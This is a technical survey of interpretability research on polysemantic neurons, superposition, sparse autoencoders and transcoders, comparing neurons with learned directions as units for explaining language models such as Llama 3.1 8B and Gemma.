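Polysemantic neurons are easy to find. In the SoLU experiments, evaluators could find a single rule for the strongest activations of only about 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models. Counting polysemantic neurons is harder because, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out, the inputs that activate a neuron may share a word form. For instance, a neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may simply detect the word "bank".

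Annotators can also see a single meaning where there is none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators read sets of sentences that most strongly activated a coordinate of the final layer, and found a common pattern in 80% of the sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, and in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. One coordinate seemed to have three incompatible meanings in three collections of text, so a description based on one collection may not hold in another.

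The premise that features are directions is an approximation. Some features may need more than one dimension. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and so do the months. This evidence is disputed, because Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

The claim that features outnumber neurons is the hardest to check, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that language models can produce facts about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A layer with a few thousand neurons doesn't have enough for one per person. This evidence is only suggestive, because it doesn't count the features.

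If features are directions and outnumber the neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, regardless of how individual neurons respond. In this argument, polysemantic neurons are mainly evidence that features do outnumber neurons. That evidence is weak because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

### Rotated features and crowded ones

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron responds to both features. The neurons are now polysemantic, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back aligns each feature with a single neuron again.

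*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that this can happen even where an elementwise nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes. Mixing may also help a network compute. To multiply $x$ and $y$, for example, it could use the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big]$, which makes neurons that respond to $x + y$ and $x - y$ more useful than neurons that respond to $x$ and $y$.

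Now suppose the layer has to represent three features with its two neurons. At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, so at least one pair of features must overlap. Rotation preserves angles, so no choice of basis can remove this overlap, which is called superposition. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, also distinguishes an unknown choice of basis from a space with too many features for its dimensions.

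We can't distinguish the two cases by looking at a single neuron, since in both it responds to several features. The cases differ in the dot products between the features' directions. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition by Prieto and colleagues that doesn't mention neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with another's, and a single decoder can still recover all of their values to a given accuracy. The rotated pair doesn't meet this definition because its directions don't overlap.

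### Five features in a plane

The smallest example with a clear pattern is a pentagon, in which five features lie in a plane along unit vectors at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The table shows how three possible axes respond when a single feature is present with strength 1.

| Feature | Axis at 0° | Axis at 45° | Axis at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0°) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 (72°) | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
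| 3 (144°) | −0.81 | −0.16 | 0.59 |
| 4 (216°) | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.59 |
| 5 (288°) | 0.31 | −0.45 | −0.95 |

An axis has zero response to a feature only if the two are perpendicular. The line perpendicular to an axis can contain at most one of the five directions, because no two of them are opposite each other. Every possible axis therefore responds to at least four features.

No other arrangement would reduce the total overlap. For $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues give the classical bound

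$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

which is 7.5 for five directions in a plane. The pentagon reaches it exactly.

We can still read all five features if we use five directions and a nonlinearity. To read feature 1, we take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, subtract 0.31 and replace negative results with zero. When only one feature is present, the result is 0.69 if it is feature 1, which we can rescale to 1, and zero if it is any other feature. The same procedure reads each of the other features along its own direction. Two perpendicular axes with thresholds could isolate at most two of the five.

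The procedure fails for some combinations. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation vector as a weaker feature 2. No decoder can distinguish the two cases. Superposition is therefore useful only if the network seldom has to represent such combinations.

### What trained toy models do

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether networks learn such arrangements. Its main model compresses $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then reconstructs them:

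$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by feature importance. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Replacing $W$ with $OW$ for any orthogonal $O$ leaves $W^\top W$, and hence the output, unchanged. The hidden layer therefore has no privileged axes, so the experiment isolates superposition.

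Without the ReLU, the network gave perpendicular directions to the $m$ most important features and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. It did the same with the ReLU when features were usually present. As features became rarer, the network with the ReLU also stored less important ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. With two dimensions and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the feature directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

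A two-feature example from Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity has this effect. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent, and each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden number can store $h = f_1 - f_2$ and read the features back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This fails only when both features are present, because $h$ is then 0 and both are read as absent. The expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing $f_1$ alone and always reporting $f_2$ as absent has an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing the hidden number is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

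The nonlinearity matters as much as the sparsity, because a linear decoder can explain only half of each feature's variance in this example, however rare the features are.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studied a related model with a quadratic activation function. For independent features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, sharing a dimension can be optimal only if their kurtosis is above 3, the Gaussian value. Below that, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is either 0 or 1 before scaling has a kurtosis of about 18 if it is present 5% of the time, and below 3 if it is present between about 21% and 79% of the time.

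*Toy Models of Superposition* also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. To calculate a feature's fraction, it projected every feature's vector, including the feature's own, onto that feature's direction and added up the squares. It then divided the squared length of the feature's own vector by this sum. The fraction is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for one in an opposite pair and 2/5 for one in a pentagon. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/3 for triangles. The paper suggests that this neat geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

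Correlations between features change the arrangement. The network tends to make correlated features perpendicular, which keeps them from interfering, and to put features that rarely occur together in opposite directions. If there isn't room for two correlated features, it represents only their sum, which is their first principal component.

Another version of the model adds a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. This is the version described earlier, with ten features and five neurons. When features were present only 5–8% of the time, the best network represented eight of the ten, and every neuron was polysemantic. The privileged axes still influence the form of superposition, because each feature tends to occupy a small set of neurons rather than an arbitrary direction.

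Since that task doesn't need the hidden ReLU, the paper also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Computing this takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can represent 20 features without sharing. With 100 features, the network again used one feature per neuron when features were common, and superposition when they were rare.

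In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron suggest a single meaning, but its weak activations come from several features. "Softmax Linear Units" raises the same concern about real neurons.

Some neurons represented features with unequal weights. One might read feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then write to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength. A interferes with B's output at strength 4, but B interferes with A's output at only ¼. Another neuron cancels the large interference by pushing B's output down, and the output ReLU removes any negative result.

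These experiments prove that networks can store features in superposition and compute with them. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers chose the features, made them sparse and gave the network fewer dimensions than features.

### Sharing a neuron by chance

Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. *Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates this with an autoencoder that has $n$ features and $m \ge n$ hidden neurons. The autoencoder computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(WW^\top x)$, where row $W_i$ of $W$ lists the weights between feature $i$ and the hidden neurons. Training presents one feature at a time and penalises the L1 norm of the hidden activities, which is the sum of their absolute values.

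Two forces act on each weight $W_{ik}$ between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. The reconstruction loss makes the weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty with strength $\lambda$ shrinks it at a constant rate. Ignoring constant factors and interference between features, its absolute value changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = \big(1 - \|W_i\|^2\big)|W_{ik}| - \lambda$$

Weights above $\lambda/(1 - \|W_i\|^2)$ grow and the rest shrink. This threshold rises as a feature's total weight approaches 1, until only one neuron is left, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

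With $m$ neurons, two features start with the same leading neuron with probability $1/m$. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, so the output ReLU removes the interference and both features can keep the neuron. Each pair of features therefore ends up sharing a neuron with probability about $1/(2m)$. With $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so we should expect roughly $n^2/(4m)$ polysemantic neurons.

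For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with it fairly well. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to eliminate polysemanticity, since some polysemantic neurons remain until the number of neurons is close to the square of the number of features.

Features that share a neuron in this way have opposite directions, so no rotation can separate them. But another solution with an equally low loss gives each feature its own neuron. Overlapping directions alone therefore don't prove that a layer has too few dimensions for its features. Shi and colleagues point out that proving this would require counting more recoverable features than dimensions.

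A commenter on the post objected that none of its training examples contains two features at once. If some did, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might undo the sharing. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure how much this matters. They also acknowledge that developers don't commonly use such an activity penalty. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the same idea, finds that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

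The two explanations are compatible, and nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is accidental. The repair depends on the cause. If a neuron's features share it by accident, the post suggests copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and training further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. If the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own, this repair would need a wider layer.

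### How a sparse autoencoder fixes directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the network unchanged and looks for the features' directions in its activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, approximate an activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\,d_i, \qquad f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the learned directions, and together they form the dictionary. The numbers $f_i$ are the SAE's latents, and there are usually many more of them than $x$ has coordinates. The vectors $e_i$ and the offsets $b$ and $c_i$ are also learned. Training minimises

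$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|\Big]$$

The penalty is the L1 norm of the latents, adjusted for the lengths of the directions. Without this adjustment, the SAE could bring the penalty close to zero by making every latent tiny and every direction long. Zavatone-Veth found the same loophole in the theorem of Whittington and colleagues.

As in any autoencoder, the reconstruction error alone would leave the latents free to rotate, but the L1 norm changes under rotation. Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the norm from 1 to 1.41. A penalty on squared latents would be 1 in both cases, so, like an isotropic Gaussian prior, it would not select axes. The ReLU also restricts rotation because it prevents negative latents. The same rotation turns (0, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71), which the encoder cannot produce.

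Many SAEs replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. TopK also depends on the axes, because rotating a vector with few nonzero entries usually produces one with many.

In the pentagon, an SAE could learn five latents, one for each feature. It can also separate two features that share a neuron with opposite signs by giving each sign its own latent. The features are then axis-aligned again, in a wider space than the network uses.

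The penalty favors the true features only if they are sparse enough. Suppose two features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If each has its own latent, the L1 norm is 1 when one feature is present and 2 when both are. After a 45-degree rotation, it is 1.41 in either case, if we ignore the ban on negative latents. The true axes therefore have the lower average penalty only if inputs with one feature are more than 1.41 times as common as inputs with both. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) similarly concludes that, in SAEs generally, latents become polysemantic when features often occur together, whether or not they are positively correlated.

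SAEs and disentanglement methods have much the same goal, a representation in which each coordinate stands for one property. Disentanglement methods usually train the representation itself to separate a handful of factors, such as position and size, that always have some value. An SAE leaves the original representation unchanged and is designed for a huge number of features, nearly all of them absent from any given input. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes disentanglement as imposing a strong privileged basis on representations that don't have one by default. That would solve the problem of rotated features, but not the problem of having more features than coordinates.

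The paper also suggests that superposition may partly explain why disentanglement is difficult. If images depend on many rare features, a small latent space has to store them in superposition. A sum of sparse variables looks more Gaussian as the number of variables grows, so a Gaussian prior may even encourage superposition.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet comparison

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

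Since every earlier MLP layer writes to the stream, the SAE's latents might just correspond to individual neurons in those layers. To check, the researchers took a random subset of latents from the smallest SAE and correlated each one with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The inputs that activated a latent had almost nothing in common with those that activated even its best-matching neuron. The latents also did not correlate strongly with coordinates of the stream. In earlier work on a small one-layer transformer, the team had likewise found no strongly correlated neuron for most latents.

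This is good evidence that the SAE found something other than single neurons, but a low correlation does not make a neuron uninterpretable. The researchers tested interpretability separately on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a description of each and used it to predict further activations. The predictions were considerably better on average for the latents.

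### Is there only one dictionary?

An SAE's latents can no longer be rotated freely, but several dictionaries might still fit equally well. In the classical theory of sparse dictionaries, the spark is the smallest number of linearly dependent directions in the dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the basic result that if the spark is greater than $2k$, each vector has at most one representation that uses $k$ or fewer directions.

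In the pentagon, any two directions are linearly independent but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. A representation with one feature is therefore unique, but one with two features may not be, which is why features 1 and 3 together can look like feature 2.

That result assumes a known dictionary. When the directions are unknown too, *Position* (2025), which calls for more consistent SAE features, lists two conditions under which the data determine them up to order and scale. The dictionary must satisfy a condition such as the one on spark, and the latents must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* cites a proof that a TopK SAE with exactly the right sparsity and no reconstruction error meets the spark condition. Real SAEs have substantial reconstruction error, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

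Training may also favor the wrong dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so there are only two true features. A random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two, for a wide range of penalties. An SAE can therefore split a feature into many latents even when the feature has no finer structure.

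Another failure, called absorption, occurs when one feature implies another. The word "short" begins with S, so an SAE can include the direction for "begins with S" in its direction for "short". The latent for S-words can then stay inactive on "short", which lowers the penalty without harming the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found this in the language model Gemma-2-2B, where a latent that detected most words beginning with S was inactive on "short" and another latent supplied the "begins with S" direction instead. Someone who looked only at the first latent would wrongly conclude that the model had not encoded the initial S.

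*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming that sparse features generated the data.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) distinguish the stability of an SAE's dictionary from that of its codes, the latent values it assigns to each input. They prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on the same inputs. Even if every training run found the same directions, the resulting SAEs could therefore detect different features in the same input.

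They also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct every input well and satisfy some further conditions. The main condition is that the directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular. Latents must also occur in varied combinations and with varied strengths, so that no two always appear together.

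To test how stable SAEs are, Nelson and colleagues trained the same SAE several times with different random seeds and matched the directions between runs. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active on the real data. They used activations from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, and synthetic data with known random directions. The table gives the average cosine similarity of matched directions, followed by the overlap of the active latents, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

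| Similarity of directions / overlap of active latents | Synthetic | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| TopK with negative latents allowed | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| Full method, with a stronger encoder | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

For Pythia with standard TopK, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents had an active match in the other run. Allowing negative latents raised that number to about 31. The full method also encourages directions that are active together to be perpendicular, and computes the latents in several steps instead of one. It recovered the synthetic dictionary almost perfectly. On the real activations, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the three but also the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation. Real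 activations, unlike the synthetic data, may also not come from a single sparse dictionary.

SAEs agreed more closely in other comparisons. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues with two SAEs of 3,072 latents each. In that experiment, 94% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Agreement also depends on the training objective. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained purely to preserve the model's output learned different features with each seed, while those trained to reconstruct activations were stable across seeds.

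The latents an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary, so agreement between seeds doesn't prove that they are the model's basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It used about four of its own latents to reconstruct each direction and explained 55% of the variance in the directions, which suggests that many of the larger dictionary's latents are combinations of more general ones.

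Gerasimov and colleagues studied which latents reappear when an SAE is trained from a different seed. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones were mostly rare and responded to superficial properties of the text. Yet the unstable latents were concentrated in subspaces that recurred from run to run, rather than pointing in random directions. The researchers think that each run learned a different basis for the same subspace. If so, rotational ambiguity remains in these small parts of the dictionary, where only the subspace has a meaning that carries over from one SAE to the next.

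## Do neurons or learned directions make better units?

A trained model has only one set of neurons, so, unlike with learned directions, we don't have to ask whether another set would fit equally well. Neurons also reproduce their layer's activations exactly. Researchers turned away from them because many neurons respond to unrelated things and a layer may have more features than neurons. In 2025 and 2026, several teams compared neurons with learned directions on the same tasks, and the neurons did much better than these problems would suggest.

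Most of these comparisons involve transcoders as well as SAEs. A transcoder is a wide, sparse layer that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each of its latents reads the input along an encoder direction and adds to the output along a decoder direction.

Which unit is better depends on what we want from it. The table covers MLP layers only.

| Standard | Question | Better unit |
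|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | How few units account for a behaviour? | About equal |
| Faithfulness | Does the model still make the same predictions when only a few units per layer are active? | Neurons, after a small correction |
| Reconstruction | How closely do those few units reproduce the layer's output? | Transcoder latents |
| Readability | Can we tell what activates a unit? | About equal for strong activations, learned latents for weaker ones |
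| Coverage | Can a single unit detect a given concept? | Neurons for most concepts tested, transcoder latents for specific phrases |

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that handle subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for choosing each circuit and 40 more for testing it.

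To test a circuit $C$, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and measured the remaining preference, $m(C)$. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ means that every unit has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit's units and keeping the rest. The result, which they call completeness, should be close to 0, since otherwise units outside the circuit can do the same job.

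They chose the units by estimating how much each one affects the preference. Their first method, Integrated Gradients, moves a unit's activation in ten steps from its value in the partner sentence to its value in the original. It averages the gradient of the preference over these steps and multiplies that average by the total change in activation.

With this method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. The output is the neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix, so the two circuits describe the same computation in different coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that the sizes differ because an elementwise operation singles out the neuron axes, while nothing singles out the output axes. A neuron that matters for a task counts as one unit in a neuron circuit, but its effect on the output is spread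 over thousands of coordinates.

This comparison is one of the most direct tests of whether a privileged basis matters in practice, but it changes the number of units as well as the basis. Each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. Rotating the 14,336 activations at random would be a stricter control because it would keep their number the same, but Arora and colleagues compared only the model's own axes and SAE latents.

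Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits under Integrated Gradients. A better attribution method, RelP, closed this gap. When it computes gradients, RelP treats the attention weights, the divisor in the normalisation and part of the activation function as constants, so one backward pass is enough. It also halves the gradient at the product in a gated MLP, because multiplying the input by the gradient would otherwise count the product twice. For example, if the two factors are 3 and 4, and both are proportional to the input, the result without halving is $4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4 = 24$ instead of 12.

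With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP affects only which neurons are selected for the circuit, because the final test uses the unmodified model. The hundredfold reduction therefore came from the choice of units, and RelP accounts only for the improvement from nearly matching the SAEs to matching them. The main results also held without partner sentences and in two Gemma 2 models.

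A small circuit can still contain neurons that are hard to interpret. In one agreement circuit, neuron 4140 of layer 17 had positive activations on plural nouns in several languages, which fits the circuit's task. Neuron 12056 of layer 19 had negative activations on plural subjects in English, but its positive activations seemed to come from Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to".

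Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Earlier work with transcoders had found the same groups in a different model. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups. Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

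Selecting 23 of the 257 neurons makes the circuit look easier to interpret than it is, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A follow-up from the same team, *ADAG* (2026), groups and describes the neurons automatically. Circuits of transcoder latents need grouping too, which can take a researcher one or two hours per circuit. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group the latents. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group of latents for the intermediate state or country.

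### Neurons on an SAE benchmark

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had already scored neurons on a benchmark designed for SAEs. They tested ordinary neurons and a thresholded version that keeps only the ten most active neurons for each token. The table gives some of their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with a randomly initialised network for comparison.

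| | Neurons | Ten most active neurons | SAE | Transcoder | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Detecting concepts from a few units | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Share of variance explained | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |

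Thresholding made neurons nearly as easy to describe as SAE latents (first row), so much of the difficulty in describing neurons seems to come from their weaker activations. But the thresholded neurons leave out most of what the layer does. The ten strongest neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, and they detected concepts less well than units in a random network.

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage. This conclusion is less secure because the random network's scores are not far below the others in the first two rows. A benchmark that barely separates trained networks from random ones can't be expected to separate two good sets of units. The random network also has low absorption, so low absorption alone is not evidence of good units.

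One of the researchers also examined 50 units of each kind without knowing which kind each one was. The researcher found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 32 of the thresholded neurons, 35 of the SAE latents and 23 of the transcoder latents. In this small sample, neurons were about as readable as SAE latents, mainly because most units of both kinds were unreadable. Transcoder latents were more readable, largely because more of them responded to surface patterns such as a particular word.

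Most of the transcoder's latents were not copies of neurons. Only 5.7% of the neurons had an output direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent's decoder direction, and 41% had no similarity above 0.3. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the model doesn't use.

### Neurons inside transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) come closest to a published reply in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of the most active latents are close copies of neurons.

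They first had to define a neuron's input direction, because a gated neuron reads its input along two. Its activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is roughly $gu$ and its gradient with respect to the input is

$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, this points roughly along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate units. The split would also separate the two unrelated meanings of neuron 12056.

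They call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. These thresholds are far above chance, since two random directions in the 2,560-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value.

Neuron features are a minority of the latents but account for most of the activations. In transcoders of equal width, placed two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, they made up 5.9%, 8.9%, 15.6% and 37.1% of the dictionary. They accounted for 57.9%, 63.8%, 73.7% and 82.8% of all activations. Their share of the dictionary grows partly because the larger models have more neurons.

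These figures use the lower threshold and a single layer. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of activations ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders when averaged over the second half of each model. The overlap is higher than Ye and colleagues found, partly because they set a stricter threshold and looked at a middle layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked which latents recur when a transcoder is retrained from a different random seed. They counted a latent as recurring if the other run had a latent whose two directions were both more than 0.7 similar to its own. The counts below are for their own transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active latents per token.

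| Latents in the transcoder | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred at every width in the table. In the widest transcoder, only about 1% of the other latents did. Widening the transcoder from 256,000 to 1 million latents added 1,600 recurring latents. The total number of recurring latents, 22,000, is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if we count each sign separately. In SAEs trained on the same layer's output, 83.4% of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

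However, the result depends on how the transcoder enforces sparsity. The transcoder above uses the TopK rule, while another common type, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold. A JumpReLU transcoder with a width of 262,000 had 67,000 recurring latents but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring latents were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these latents, which weakens their claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the model.

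They also compared the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. A transcoder's Jacobian is $\sum_f d_f e_f^\top$, where the sum runs over the active latents and $e_f$ and $d_f$ are their encoder and decoder directions. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Using only the neuron features in the transcoder's sum gave the same similarity, while using only the other latents gave about 0.05.

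This is partly built into the definition. The layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, so a latent that shares both directions with a neuron must match part of it. The low value for the remaining latents is more informative, because a latent that combined several neurons could also have matched the sum. The test covers only small changes, and with a similarity of 0.3, even the whole transcoder matches the layer's local behaviour poorly.

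An arithmetic example suggests that the other latents matter more than this test implies. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same subspace, and removing their contributions lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 latents closest to neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The 24 evidently contribute to the computation, because removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, though Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training.

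### Reproducing the layer or the model's behaviour

We can judge a sparse substitute for an MLP layer by how well it reproduces the layer's output or by how well it preserves the model's predictions. How neurons compare with transcoders depends on which measure we use. If we keep only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and do nothing else, they do badly on both measures, and the error in the layer's output exceeds the output's variance.

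Shabalin and Piotrowski improved this by training a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. Across their models, this brought predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, although the error in the layer's output was still higher. They infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence and the transcoders received no such correction.

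Even an accurate reconstruction may use the wrong units. *Sparse Transformer* shows this in a model with only a few active neurons per layer, using the neurons' output directions as the ground truth. A transcoder reproduced the layer's output with a normalised error of 0.01, but its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 to the true ones. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

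### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Neurons are surprisingly good at detecting many concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, programming languages and toxicity, and picked the most informative unit for each task. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons beat transcoder latents on 79 tasks, lost on 15 and roughly tied on 19. Neurons also had the higher average score in every other model the study covered.

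Neurons did much worse than transcoder latents on specific two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best single unit from the first six layers and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of phrases when the units were transcoder latents and 0.0% when they were neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%. The transcoder result depended heavily on the training method, since a plainer transcoder for Qwen reached only 2.6%.

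Information about these phrases is spread over several neurons. When a classifier for Gemma 3 4B used eight neurons instead of one to separate texts with the phrase from similar texts without it, its average score was at least 0.98 out of 1 in each of the six layers. No single neuron was dedicated to the phrase, as we would expect if a layer has too few neurons to give each phrase its own. The result also shows that a unit can do well on a classification task without representing the concept it detects.

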